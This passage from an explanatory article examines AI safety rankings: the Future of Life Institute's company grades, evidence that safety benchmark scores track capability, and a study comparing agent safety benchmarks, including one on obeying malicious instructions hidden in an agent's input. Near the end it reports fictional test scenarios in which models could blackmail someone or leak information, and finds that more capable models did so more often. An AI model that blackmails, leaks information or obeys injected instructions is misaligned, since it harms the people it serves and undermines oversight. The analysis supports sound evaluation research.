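Governments also affect how quickly labs release models. In late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, which made a mandatory US slowdown less likely. But national rivalry can also hold back a release. On 12 June the US government barred Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Leaderboards played no known part in either case.

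There is stronger evidence that rankings affect what labs train for than that they affect how fast labs move. In his memo, Altman links a place on Arena to a particular kind of training data, and Meta had earlier submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned to please Arena's voters. No comparable document links a lab's rank to shorter safety testing.

### Ranking labs on safety

If labs compete for rank, ranking them on safety would be one remedy. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, does this twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The graders used public information and whatever the companies supplied.

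Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. Meta rose two places to fourth, xAI fell three to seventh and Mistral came last. NDTV leaves the order of the Chinese companies unclear, placing DeepSeek both fifth and just behind xAI. The experts judged the whole industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

The grades are therefore more informative than the ranks. A headline that Anthropic "leads" on safety would be correct, but its grade was only a C+, and the experts considered the companies behind it even weaker. A capability leaderboard has no pass mark, so first place always looks like success.

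Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so a low grade on the index may partly reflect missing answers. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, which it lets anyone download and modify. The objection is partly reasonable, because a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded or monitor every use of it. But this lack of control is also a safety concern, and it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey.

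So far there is little sign that grades make labs more careful. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Nobody can observe whether the companies would have weakened them further without the index. A low grade also hurts a company less than losing a customer, unless buyers or regulators start to use the grades.

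The 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, found that scores rose with general capability on many safety benchmarks, which look more objective than policy assessments because they test models. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a stronger model, and a ranking on such a benchmark would largely repeat the capability ranking.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. Three of them covered enough models to compare. AgentHarm checks how much of a harmful task an agent carries out, InjecAgent checks whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in its material, and R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. They ranked the same 18 models very differently. In these examples, higher scores are safer, and the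 last column is the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless:

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Each of the first three models is the safest of all 18 by one of these measures. Llama's first place on AgentHarm also needs careful interpretation, because the score measures how much of the harmful task an agent completes, regardless of whether it refused. A weak model that tries to do harm and fails can therefore look as safe as one that declines. Wang and colleagues don't establish how much of Llama's score comes from failed attempts, but Llama is a small model, so inability plausibly explains part of it.

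R-Judge has a different weakness. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that a model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, because it finds every unsafe record, and a precision of 52.7%, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its F1 score is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. A lab could therefore improve its rank by making its model answer "unsafe" more often, whether or not the model got better at distinguishing them.

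The link between safety scores and capability also depends on the measure. Across 20 models, R-Judge's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the academic test MMLU, which supports Ren and colleagues' concern. The share of harmless records judged correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge behaved less safely on average (correlation −0.44).

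With about 20 models, these correlations are uncertain. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge's harmless records, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The disagreement between the benchmarks is easier to trust because it is visible in the scores themselves. Each test measures a different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a fault in any of them. But it could let a lab choose a safety benchmark on which its model does well, as labs already do with capability benchmarks.
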